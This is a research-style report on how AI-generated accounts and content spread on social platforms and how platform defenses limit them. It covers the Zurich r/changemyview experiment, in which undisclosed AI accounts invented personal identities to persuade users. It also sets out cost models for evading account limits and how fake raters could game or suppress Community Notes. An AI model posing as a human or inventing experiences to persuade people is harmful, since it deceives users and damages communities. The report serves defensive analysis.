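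Other campaigns aim to reduce someone else's reach. The Chinese user who described the Takaichi campaign also claimed that operators had provoked Hui Bo, a critic on X, with abusive replies and then filed thousands of reports against his answers. The user said the operators had also created dozens of lookalike accounts so that people searching for Hui would find the copies. Such reports can trigger moderation even if X's ranking ignores them. By November 29, 2025, X had restricted Hui's account, and its search showed several imitations. OpenAI could not confirm whether the reports had caused the restriction.

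## Do limits on media, posting and new accounts reduce synthetic reach?

An operator with enough accounts can flood a site, vote up its own posts or surround a critic with imitations, as in the campaign against Hui Bo. A site can respond without changing how its feed ranks posts, by limiting what accounts can post, how often they can post and who can open one. Operators then shift to whatever the site still allows, so a limit reduces a campaign's reach only if the alternative costs more or works less well.

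### Images and video

AI-generated pictures gave little-known Facebook accounts very large audiences as early as 2023. *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) studied 125 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 such pictures, including log cabins and children with cakes. A picture of Jesus as a crab drew 209,000 reactions. One picture of a kitchen got 40 million views and was among Facebook's 20 most-viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023. By April 2024 the median Page had 81,000 followers. The operators seemed to want money or attention rather than political influence. Some sent people to websites full of ads, and others offered products that didn't exist.

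Facebook's recommender probably accounted for much of the Pages' reach. Between the second quarter of 2021 and the third quarter of 2023, the share of Feed views that went to posts from sources users weren't connected to rose from 8% to 24%. One Page that had posted mostly links switched to pictures, perhaps because its operator thought the recommender preferred them. Some Pages had advantages unrelated to pictures. Fifty had changed their names, and one had belonged to a touring band until somebody apparently hijacked it. The band's Page had about 9,400 followers, then gained more than 300,000 in a week, which looks more like fake accounts than sudden popularity.

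DiResta and Goldstein chose these Pages because they posted many AI pictures, so the study can't show whether similar Pages with only text would have grown more slowly.

Fact-checkers at Science Feedback have since measured how much AI imagery people see. *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in October 2025. The researchers used keywords to collect about 3.3 million posts on topics such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine, then drew 500 posts per platform and country. A video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be drawn as one with 10,000, so the sample reflects what people saw rather than what accounts posted. The table uses figures from Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, and its last column is the product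 of the other two.

| Platform | Misleading posts in the sample | Misleading posts with AI images or video | Share of the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25% | 24% | 6.0% |
| YouTube | 12% | 19% | 2.3% |
| Facebook | 15% | 7% | 1.1% |
| X | 11% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 8% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1% | none found | none found |

Misleading AI imagery was about 30 times as common in the TikTok sample as in the Instagram one. All six platforms allow images and video, so permission to post media can't explain most of the difference. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) also found much less synthetic imagery in Instagram's search results than in TikTok's, and suggests this is because TikTok often recommends strangers' videos. Instagram now does this too, so the gap may shrink.

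The percentages overstate what a typical user sees because half of the keywords were ambiguous or typical of misinformation. They also include misleading posts from anyone, not only organized campaigns.

Most AI video on these platforms is probably junk made for advertising money, but an influence operation could use the same production methods. Kapwing, which sells video-editing tools, opened new accounts and counted what the recommenders showed them. It classed 59% of the TikTok videos as "AI slop", according to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*. In an earlier test, 21% of the first 500 YouTube Shorts were AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*. Kapwing also found 278 YouTube channels that posted only such videos and had a total of 63 billion views, according to Search Engine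 Journal. 404 Media's *The Hyperpersonalized AI Slop Silo Machine Is Here* argues that personalized feeds encourage AI content for ever smaller niches.

### What a text-only rule leaves open

AI imagery spreads somewhat better than other misinformation on X. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examined 82,076 misleading X posts with user-written corrections that other users had rated helpful. A language model identified 6,024 corrections (7.3%) that described the post as AI-generated. Those posts got 16% more reposts and 12% more views than the rest, after adjusting for topic, media type, follower count and other differences.

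Only 13% of the AI posts had no image or video, compared with 30% of the others. A ban on media would therefore have kept out most of the AI posts counted, but the count probably leaves out a lot of AI text. People can often see that a picture is fake, while a well-written paragraph from a language model looks like any other, so the corrections probably missed most AI text. Science Feedback didn't count AI text.

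Operators can also switch formats. In the same data, posts with a video got about 46% more reposts than posts without media. If the video caused the whole difference, three text posts would get about as many reposts as two video posts, and a language model can write text posts almost for free. Posts with images got more reposts than posts without media but fewer views, so a ban on images might not reduce exposure at all.

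A ban on images would not have stopped some of the best-known AI accounts on Reddit, which used only text. In 2025, University of Zurich researchers were caught posting AI-generated comments in r/changemyview, a subreddit for written debate, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. The subreddit's moderators counted about 1,700 comments.

A site that accepts links can still lead users to synthetic content on other websites. The firm Graphite estimated in early 2026 that about half of the articles it examined were mostly AI-generated, though the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) warns that detectors struggle when people and AI write together. Operators can also plant articles in real news outlets. Reddit, Medium and Patreon prohibit sending users to AI content elsewhere that breaks their rules, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), but to enforce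 this they have to examine pages they don't control. The Facebook spammers used a picture to attract attention and put a link in the first comment.

Banning media harms honest users. A farmer couldn't show other farmers a photo of a sick cow, and someone caught in a flood couldn't post a video of it.

No study seems to have isolated the effect of a media ban on a campaign's reach. Reddit could measure it by comparing subreddits that change their image rules with similar ones that don't. The comparison group is necessary, since a community may ban images because it has a spam problem.

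### Posting limits and friction before sharing

A rate limit caps how many posts an account may make in a given time, which can stop one account from filling a chronological feed. Most honest users would never reach a generous limit, but a reporter covering a flood minute by minute might.

An operator can get around a posting limit by using more accounts. Suppose an account costs $2 and survives for 20 days. Each post costs a fifth of a cent if the account can post 50 times a day, and two cents if it can post only five times. Two cents is ten times as much but still very little, so rate limits do little where accounts are cheap. Volume may also not matter much to some of these operators. In the data from X, accounts that posted AI-generated misleading content averaged 1.4 posts each, against 2.4 for accounts that posted other misleading content, though this counts only posts with a helpful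 correction.

Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Reddit also uses the speed at which an account tries to write or post to help detect bots. Operators can program their software to wait so that it avoids this check.

Adding a step before reposting can make people less likely to pass a post along. Before the 2020 US election, Twitter prompted users to add a comment before they reposted something, though they could leave it blank. The company reported that sharing fell by about 20%, and it dropped the prompt that December.

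A cut of this size can greatly reduce the reach of a post that depends on reposts. Suppose 1,000 people initially see a false post, and every 100 viewers bring in 90 more by reposting it. The post ends up with 10,000 viewers. If reposting falls by a fifth, every 100 viewers bring in only 72 more, and the total drops to about 3,600, as it would for a true story that spread the same way.

Friction on reposting should help most on a following-only timeline, less on TikTok, which depends less on reposts, and not at all on Hacker News, which has no repost button. No published study seems to have tested sharing prompts or rate limits against a known campaign.

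### Account age, reputation and invitations

Many sites trust new accounts less than old ones. Hacker News requires karma before a user can flag stories, and Reddit's spam filters have used account age since at least 2021. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026) describes how, in 2021, Reddit accidentally showed a moderator the internal notes of a filter called spamurai. One note on a removed comment listed an account age of 0.06 days (about an hour and a half), −1 karma and four reports, along with the user's internet provider, email domain and browser.

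These thresholds shut out some of the people a site needs most. If a lawyer who helped draft the dairy law joins a forum to correct the false claim about it, an account-age requirement may keep them from posting until the discussion is over. A whistleblower with a new account has the same problem.

Operators can buy or steal old accounts, as the Facebook Pages show, or open accounts a year before they need them. A karma requirement is harder to meet by waiting, but AI agents can earn karma by chatting about football or cows.

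An operator also has to keep its accounts from being banned. The Zurich researchers said they opened 34 accounts and that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, so nobody else could see what those accounts posted. Thirteen remained, or about one working account for every 2.6 opened. A more experienced operator might lose fewer.

In January 2025, Reddit moderators reported that bot farms were using a new privacy feature to hide their posting histories, according to PPC Land (2026). One moderator wanted to let accounts hide their histories only after a year, to increase "the $ cost of bot farming to reduce bot farms."

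Requiring invitations is another way to make fake accounts harder to create. Lobsters, a link-sharing site similar to Hacker News, admits only people whom a member has invited, so an operator has to deceive or pay a real member to get in. The vote-counting defense tested on Digg's records similarly made fake accounts depend on links from real users. Lobsters also shows publicly who invited whom, so if several fake accounts appear, moderators can trace them to the member who let them in. The site grows slowly, and its new members tend to resemble the old ones. It is too small to show how invitations would work on a site that operators badly want to enter.

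### Proof that an account is human

On March 25, 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that Reddit would ask accounts that behave like bots to confirm that a person is behind them. Accounts that fail the check may face restrictions, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Reddit would also label permitted bots as apps. Huffman said the checks would be rare and that Reddit would not verify everyone.

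| Method | What it shows | How an operator could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Somebody performed a physical action, such as touching a phone | One person confirms many accounts |
| Biometric service such as World ID | A distinct person exists, without a name | Pay people to verify accounts and hand them over |
| Government ID | A distinct person with a legal identity | Pay people, or use stolen documents |

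Reddit prefers to avoid government ID except where the law requires it, as in the United Kingdom and Australia. Passkeys are the least intrusive method, but PPC Land notes that one passkey could verify many accounts without Reddit knowing whether one person or many were behind them. Honest users most dislike the methods that would best limit how many accounts an operator can run, and several users said they would leave if Reddit made ID checks mandatory.

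Mistakes also harm honest users. One person described losing her Instagram account after its software mistook her for a bot, even though she had sent in videos of herself. Reddit plans to treat user reports of suspected bots as evidence, so a campaign could report its critics and force them through the checks.

Reddit isn't trying to stop people from posting AI text. Huffman called AI-assisted writing "annoying" but expects it to be part of how people communicate, and he leaves the rules to each subreddit. The operators who typed requests into ChatGPT in the campaigns OpenAI disrupted could presumably pass the check by touching a phone. The check is more of an obstacle to someone who runs thousands of accounts with AI agents.

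### Reddit's spam filters

On July 6, 2026, Reddit published figures on its updated filters, which use language models to look for coordinated behavior. Social Media Today quotes Reddit as saying it checks signals "right when an account is created".

Reddit said that each day it was blocking 23 million spam views, catching about 25,000 posts and comments, and revoking nearly two million fake votes. In March it had said that it removes an average of 100,000 accounts a day, a long-standing rate rather than a new effort. According to PPC Land, the 23 million figure estimates how often users would have seen the spam if Reddit hadn't caught it. That would have been about 920 views per post or comment, far more than most of the social media posts in OpenAI's reports received.

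Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), a critical commentary, cites a seller that charges two cents per upvote. At that price, the votes Reddit revokes each day would cost about $40,000. Novaknown estimates that 40 cents' worth of upvotes can lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote.

Reddit didn't say how many fake posts and votes it missed, so these numbers don't show how well its defenses work. It did report that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20%. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) and Social Media Today describe this as a fall over one year, while Engadget describes it as a fall from the previous quarter. Either way, the figure covers only spam that Reddit eventually recognizes, so it would leave out any campaign Reddit never detects.

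Some marketers have already adapted. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company ReachLLM helps brands get mentioned by chatbots, told Bloomberg that Reddit had removed some of the company's posts after ChatGPT cited them. The company keeps posting to replace the ones Reddit removes. Some of its clients have also created subreddits that they moderate themselves. This avoids much of Reddit's protection, since volunteer moderators made more than 52% of removals in the second half of 2025, and moderators are unlikely to remove their own advertising. An influence operation could do the same, but a new subreddit has no readers at first, so its posts would have to reach people through search engines, chatbots or Reddit's recommendations.

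### Sign-ups on small servers

Small sites face the same bots as Reddit but lack its staff and data. Szell (2026), an administrator of the Mastodon server datasci.social, reported on August 30 that attempted sign-ups had risen by more than 1,000% in a few weeks, and blamed AI bots. Mastodon is a network of independently run servers where people mostly use chronological feeds. The administrators added a rule that only humans may join, though Szell expected the bots to ignore it.

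A rise of 1,000% could mean an increase from two attempts a week to 22, and Szell didn't say how many attempts succeeded. Data from one server also can't show how common the problem is. Still, the rise is evidence against the idea that small sites escape simply because nobody bothers to attack them. The bots may not be aimed at any particular server, since software can try thousands with almost no extra effort.

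### What an extra account is worth

Raising the price of accounts hurts a campaign most where it needs many accounts for each success. It therefore works better on a shared list ranked by votes, where the accounts supply the votes, than on a personalized feed, where each post gets its own trial audience and one account can make many attempts.

Suppose an operator needs 30 early votes to reach the top of a shared page, which would have been enough on Hacker News one Saturday in 2013. On a personalized platform, suppose one video in 500 finds a large audience, each video costs five cents to generate, and an account can post 100 videos before the platform bans it. The operator then needs 30 accounts to succeed on the shared page, but only five accounts and $25 of videos on the personalized platform.

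| Price of an account | Cost of one success on the voted page | Cost of one success on the personalized platform |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $3 | $25.50 |
| $1 | $30 | $30 |
| $10 | $300 | $75 |

When accounts cost 100 times as much, manipulating the voted page also costs 100 times as much, but manipulating the personalized platform costs only about three times as much. The price of an account matters even less on a following-only timeline, because gaining followers costs much more than opening an account.

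The voted page's advantage depends on how often an operator can reuse the same accounts. If 30 accounts at $10 each can lift 20 stories before the ring detector flags them, the cost per story falls from $300 to $15. Reddit upvotes sell for two cents each, which suggests that sellers reuse accounts heavily, since a seller would need 50 votes from a $1 account to recover its cost.

A personalized platform could make account prices matter more by limiting how many videos from a new account get a trial audience. If each account got only one trial, the operator would need 500 accounts for one success, costing $5,000 at $10 each. But honest newcomers also need many attempts, and most would use up their one trial on a video nobody wanted to watch.

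## Can voters, moderators and crowd-written notes spot synthetic participants?

Once an operator has paid for accounts that pass a site's checks, the site depends on people noticing they are fake. In the earlier example, a shared page lost its advantage when fewer than about one viewer in 30,000 reported a fake post. Evidence from Hacker News and Reddit gives some idea of whether real readers report fakes more often than that.

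### Hacker News's rule against AI text

Hacker News banned bots and generated comments long before ChatGPT, according to its moderator, dang, but for years the ban appeared only in his replies to users. In 2025 he was reluctant to add it to the guidelines, partly because the technology was changing quickly and partly because he thought the community was handling the problem well. The site added it on March 11, 2026, according to AIToolly's *Hacker News Updates Guidelines* (2026). The guidelines now tell users not to post generated or AI-edited comments because the site is "for conversation between humans".

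Two weeks before the change, Marginalia's *New accounts on HN 10x more likely to use EM-dashes* (2026) compared about 700 recent comments from the whole site with about 700 from newly registered accounts. Long dashes, arrows and similar symbols appeared in 17.5% of the new accounts' comments and 1.8% of those from the whole site. Many people see long dashes as a sign of AI writing, so a good number of the newcomers were probably using a language model. The count can't separate bots from people who polish their English with a chatbot, and it would miss careful operators, such as the one in "No Bell" who told ChatGPT to avoid long dashes.

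In July 2026, dang wrote that Hacker News has a rule against AI-written text but that how to enforce it is "a separate question". The rule covers only text posted on the site. Hacker News had no similar rule for linked articles, though he thought most readers didn't want to read AI-written ones. He keeps a list of comments in which readers object to such articles, and sends it to authors who ask why readers flagged their work. Readers evidently catch some AI text, but the list can't be used to estimate how much they miss.

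He described an arms race in which models learn from people while readers develop an "allergic" reaction to anything that sounds like a model. On this account, readers react to a style, so they can miss a propagandist who writes plainly and suspect an honest person who happens to write like a chatbot.

When a user asked whether people should already be flagging suspected AI articles, dang said he wasn't sure yet. He planned to require a reason for each flag, with AI writing as one of the choices. Without reasons, it is hard to tell whether a user flagged a story because they suspected AI or because they thought it was off topic.

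The guidelines also ask readers to email the moderators rather than accuse others of astroturfing or being foreign agents, on the grounds that such accusations are usually wrong. The moderators can check data that readers don't have, such as voting records. But readers who each noticed one odd comment from the same account may never find out about one another.

The thread under dang's comment shows why Hacker News discourages accusations of AI writing. One user wrote a long reply to a comment, then decided the comment was clearly AI-written and regretted the effort. The commenter denied it, and nothing in the thread settled the matter. PulseAugur's *Online discourse shows surge in 'AI slop' accusations* summarizes an academic study of comments on Hacker News and Reddit from 2023 to 2026, which found that such accusations had risen sharply and served more to police who belongs than to detect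 AI.

### Thirty-four accounts on r/changemyview

The University of Zurich experiment on r/changemyview tested readers who had no reason to be suspicious. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies they find convincing. The subreddit has almost four million members, forbids undisclosed AI comments and, unlike most of Reddit, attracts people who enjoy checking an argument.

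From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers ran accounts that replied to these posts without disclosing that an AI had written the replies. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, describes the procedure. Software removed posts that needed recent knowledge to answer, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three versions of the AI. The models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model chose one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content. The account usually replied about 15 minutes after the post appeared, with a random delay to make the timing look natural.

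| Who wrote the reply | What the model had to work with | Replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | The post, plus the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics as guessed from past posts | 18.0% |
| Generic AI | The post alone | 16.8% |
| AI trained on the community's style | The post, and training on replies that had earned deltas | 9.0% |
| Human members | | 2.7% |

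The AI replies earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. Replies tailored to a profile of the author did only slightly better than generic ones, and the difference was within the margin of error. This suggests that an operator could persuade people on a shared page without knowing anything about them individually.

The comparison favors the AI in one respect, because each AI reply was chosen over 15 others, while the human figure includes hasty replies. The researchers therefore also compared the AI with individual members who had posted at least 30 comments, and the generic and personalized versions did better than about 98% of them. The researchers had commented on 1,061 posts but dropped those that were later deleted, leaving 478. It is unclear from the summary whether the deleted posts would have changed the result.

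A delta also shows only that an author who had asked for counterarguments publicly accepted one. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes an experiment on people who hadn't asked for any. For eight weeks, a chatbot quietly argued against each participant's position on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation in the same experiment.

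#### Who noticed

According to the researchers, no member of r/changemyview raised the concern that AI had written the comments. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on March 17, 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the community on April 26.

The archive the moderators later released contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, somewhat fewer than their first count. Even if only 20 people had read each comment, that would be about 30,000 views without a public accusation. A detection rate that low would have let the fake stay up on the shared page in the earlier example.

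Reddit's software detected the accounts better than its users did. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* attributes the shadow bans on 21 of the accounts to automated spam filters, though user reports may have helped. According to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, nobody has explained why the other 13 escaped the bans. The filters presumably reacted to signs unrelated to the quality of the argument, such as a new account or an unusual connection.

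The accounts also collected more than 10,000 karma, an average of about 300 each, so sites that use karma to decide which accounts to trust would probably have trusted them.

#### What the accounts wrote

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed the released archive in *How Far Did They Go?*. In 43% of the comments, the account claimed an identity or experience of its own, and in 46% it referred to the identity of the person or group it was arguing with. Nearly two thirds of the comments appealed to personal experience, and three quarters cited outside sources. Only 4% claimed formal credentials.

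Other readers can check a claimed doctorate, as they could have done with the invented Dr. Godsin in "No Bell", but they have no way to check a claimed personal experience. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* gives examples, including an account that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape and another that commented as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter. Doubting such a person in public would seem cruel if the story were true.

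#### The ethics dispute

The researchers apologized for breaking the subreddit's rule but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The moderators objected that they had helped many research teams but this one had never asked. They filed a complaint, and according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university formally warned the principal investigator but declined to block publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important.

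The researchers later decided not to publish. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The researchers also falsely told the profiling model, in its instructions, that the users had consented. The university promised stricter reviews. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

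Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. Exposing any influence campaign can damage a community in the same way. Other researchers are unlikely to repeat the experiment without permission, and a community that had given permission would be on its guard. The Zurich accounts are therefore a rare and imperfect test of whether unsuspecting readers notice synthetic participants.

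### How volunteer moderators look for AI text

Reddit's moderators worried about missing AI text well before the Zurich experiment. For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 volunteer moderators from communities that restricted AI content, who together moderated more than 100 subreddits. In the summer of 2023, about 4% of all subreddits had a rule about AI, compared with 20% of the largest 1%.

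Twelve of the 15 looked for telltale phrases or patterns in the writing. Six checked the account's history for signs such as a sudden change in style. Four compared a post with how regulars in that community usually write, and four looked for factual mistakes. Most also used detection software, but none trusted it enough to rely on it alone.

One of the moderators, from r/changemyview, described several layers of checks, including a conversation with the suspected user, and said that suspicious posts often differed from the same user's replies elsewhere. The Zurich accounts didn't show that sign because AI wrote everything they posted. The moderators' methods were better suited to catching a person who sometimes pastes in text from ChatGPT than an account whose posts are all written by AI.

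Seven moderators thought AI posts had become less common after their subreddit adopted a rule about them, though a moderator of r/explainlikeimfive pointed out that bots don't read rules. The seven had no way to measure the change, and AI posts may have become harder to recognize.

#### The cost of looking

AI text takes seconds to produce and minutes to assess. A moderator of r/AskHistorians, where members answer history questions at length, complained of having to read each suspicious answer in full. At five minutes each, assessing the 1,532 comments in the Zurich archive would take a moderator about 128 hours, even if someone had already picked them out from the rest of their subreddit.

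*CST* (2026) cites an estimate that Reddit's volunteer moderators together worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020, labor worth about $3.4 million a year. *Altruism as Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the volunteers who run a Facebook group for Bangladeshi students check suspected fake accounts one profile at a time and want a tool for declining many at once. An operator who creates accounts in bulk therefore has an advantage over moderators who reject them individually.

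Moderators also risk driving away good members with false accusations. Moderators of r/explainlikeimfive sometimes watch a suspect for a while before banning anyone, which leaves real bots active for longer. Lloyd and colleagues warn that moderators' rules of thumb may be biased, and that most of those interviewed seemed unaware of this. People who write in a second language could be especially at risk of false accusations.

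### Can readers or software tell?

People recognize AI posts less reliably when the posts contain only text. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025), participants rated how likely posts were to be AI-generated. The paper reports their scores as d', which is zero for guessing and rises as people get better at telling AI posts from human ones. The score was 2.83 for social media posts with both text and pictures and 0.87 for text alone. If half the posts were AI-generated and a person had no bias toward either answer, these scores would correspond to about 92% and 67% correct answers.

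Participants tended to call posts human, and mistakes in that direction help an influence campaign. The results also weaken the case for text-only sites, because removing pictures takes away the evidence people use best.

A crowd can identify AI-generated media somewhat more accurately than its individual members. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied r/RealOrAI, a subreddit where people guess whether images, videos and other media are genuine. Some posters already know the answer and give it to a bot, which reveals it 12 hours later. In 285 such cases, the community's overall verdict was right 72% of the time, while individual comments that gave a reason were right 66% of the time. Where at least four people gave reasons, the majority was right in 85% of cases, though there were only 27 such cases.

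Discussion may help because one person sometimes finds proof. Only 4% of the comments that gave reasons traced an item to its source, but 21% of the bot's later summaries of whole discussions mentioned such evidence. On a shared page, one person who looked up the source could inform everyone. This works best for pictures, which have an original somewhere, whereas a newly generated comment has no source to find.

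The community also called a third of the real items fake, and the odds that it would mistake a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month over the year. Its members were there to look for fakes, unlike the people on r/changemyview, who noticed none. A community that trained itself to be this suspicious would probably catch more synthetic personas, but it would also accuse many more real people.

#### Votes don't seem to sort out AI text

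On Reddit, votes don't seem to push down AI comments, though they could do so without anyone reporting the comments. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran a detector over long comments in 51 subreddits from 2022 to 2024. Comments it classed as AI-generated scored about the same as human comments from the same subreddit and month, and in a few cases higher.

AI text made up a small share overall, though it reached 9% in some subreddits in some months. Discussion subreddits had the least, and in r/politics the share never rose above 1.3%. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that machine-written comments had not grown faster in subreddits where people seek information than in others.

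These low figures do not measure how many campaigns exist. La Cava and colleagues set the detector to flag only text it scored as very likely to be AI-generated, and they excluded anything under 250 tokens (roughly 190 words), which left out about three quarters of all comments. They also studied ordinary use, in which people make no special effort to avoid detection, whereas a campaign operator can ask a model for short replies in a casual style.

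#### Why one flagged comment proves little

Suppose 1% of a subreddit's comments come from AI, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 1.5% of human comments. Out of 10,000 comments, it flags 80 of the 100 AI ones and about 149 human ones, so nearly two thirds of the flagged comments were written by humans.

The 1.5% comes from a real test of an old detector. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) used software that OpenAI built to recognize text from GPT-2, a 2019 model. The software flagged 1.5% of posts from Reddit in general and 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic. Some of the flagged posts may have been AI-generated. If none were, a moderator who relied on this tool would wrongly accuse the second group about a quarter more often.

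Checking whole accounts helps a great deal. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) notes that detectors sometimes misjudge single documents, but patterns become visible across large collections. The accounts in the Zurich archive posted about 46 comments each. Of that many comments, the detector in the example would flag, on average, fewer than one from a typical human account and about 37 from an AI account. A person who naturally writes like a chatbot could still have many comments flagged, so even this evidence needs a human check.

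Readers can do this only where an account's history is public, while Reddit also has the data for accounts that hide theirs.

### Notes that need agreement from both sides

On a personalized feed, the people who see a false post may be the ones least likely to object. X addresses this with Community Notes, in which volunteers write short corrections and other volunteers rate them. If a note gets high enough ratings from people who usually disagree, X displays it under the post for everyone who sees it. Elmas cites research that has found both promise and limits in Community Notes.

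X publishes the method and the code. At its center is a formula that predicts how a particular volunteer will rate a particular note, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

Software chooses the numbers that best fit all the ratings volunteers have given. The positions work like places on a political scale, although nobody is asked about politics. If two people tend to like the same notes, the software places them close together. When people at one end of the scale like a note and people at the other end dislike it, the last term accounts for the difference, and the note's helpfulness score stays low. Under the basic model, X displays a note if its helpfulness reaches about 0.40.

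Suppose 20 volunteers at one end of the scale (group A, position +1) and 20 at the other (group B, position −1) have rated a note. The overall average is 0.3, and all raters are equally generous. The table leaves out some refinements in the real system.

| Case | Group A's average | Group B's average | Simple average of all ratings | Helpfulness | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair note that both groups like | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Yes |
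| Slanted note that only A likes | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.25 | No |
| Slanted note, plus 1,000 fake raters in A | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.25 | No |
| Slanted note, plus 12 fake raters in B | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.42 | Yes |
| Fair note, plus 8 fake raters in B who reject it | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.39 | No |

In the third case, 1,000 fake accounts would easily win an ordinary vote, but they don't change the note's helpfulness because they only confirm that group A likes the note, which the software had already recorded. A voting ring on Hacker News, by contrast, gains from every extra vote until the site detects it.

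In the fourth case, twelve accounts could get around this by spending months rating notes the way group B does, then voting for the slanted note when it mattered. AI agents could do those months of rating, much as they could watch dairy videos to resemble Ana.

Blocking a note is easier than promoting one, as the last case shows, because eight accounts in one group are enough and they don't have to deceive the other group. In a 2025 simulation of Community Notes, Truong and colleagues, who built the SimSoM simulation, similarly found that bad raters making up 5 to 20% of the total could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. An operator would often prefer blocking, since a campaign with a false post on X needs the correction to stay hidden.

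X has some protection against both tactics. It excludes raters whose past votes too rarely matched the final result. Popular posts also attract far more than 40 raters, so an attacker would need many more accounts. But accounts that vote honestly on everything except a few chosen notes would keep a good record.

#### Effects and delays

Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a note cut a post's later reposts by nearly half, but its total reposts by only about 11 or 12%. These figures imply that roughly three quarters of the reposts expected without a note had already happened when the note appeared. Chuai and colleagues had found in 2024 that the launch of Community Notes did not clearly reduce engagement with misleading posts, and suggested that notes come too late for the period when posts spread fastest.

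Requiring agreement adds to the delay, because a note has to wait for raters from both sides. Most proposed notes never reach that agreement. Campaigns tend to choose divisive subjects, where one side may reject an accurate note simply because of its conclusion.

Since 2025, X has also let AI programs write notes, but people still rate them. This can get corrections proposed sooner, but it also gives the same volunteers more notes to rate. A model that learns from past ratings could also get better at pleasing raters than at being accurate.

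### Scrutiny on one page and on many feeds

Community Notes corrects posts rather than identifying fake accounts. Few of the helpful notes that Drolsbach and colleagues studied described a post as AI-generated. If a synthetic persona writes that the dairy law has made her lose sleep, there's no factual claim to correct, so volunteers may have nothing to write. A persona like this is equally hard to catch on r/changemyview, where accounts with invented memories argued publicly for four months.

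False claims are easier to challenge, and a shared page lets readers do it faster. If the claim that a law will close small dairies reaches the Hacker News front page, a reader who knows the law can reply within minutes, without waiting for two groups to agree. A campaign can just as quickly post a false rebuttal to a true story, and ordinary votes then decide which reply appears first.

On X, most people who see a claim may never see a good reply to it, while a displayed note appears with the post in every feed. But a campaign with 1,000 differently worded posts could need 1,000 notes. X can attach one note to every copy of the same picture or video, but it can't match reworded posts this way because their text isn't identical.

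The recommender can also keep a note from qualifying. If it shows the claim mostly to dairy farmers who dislike the law, few volunteers who support the law will see it and rate the note. X reduces this problem by showing contributors posts that need ratings, whether or not the posts would have appeared in their own feeds, which in effect gives those volunteers a small shared feed.
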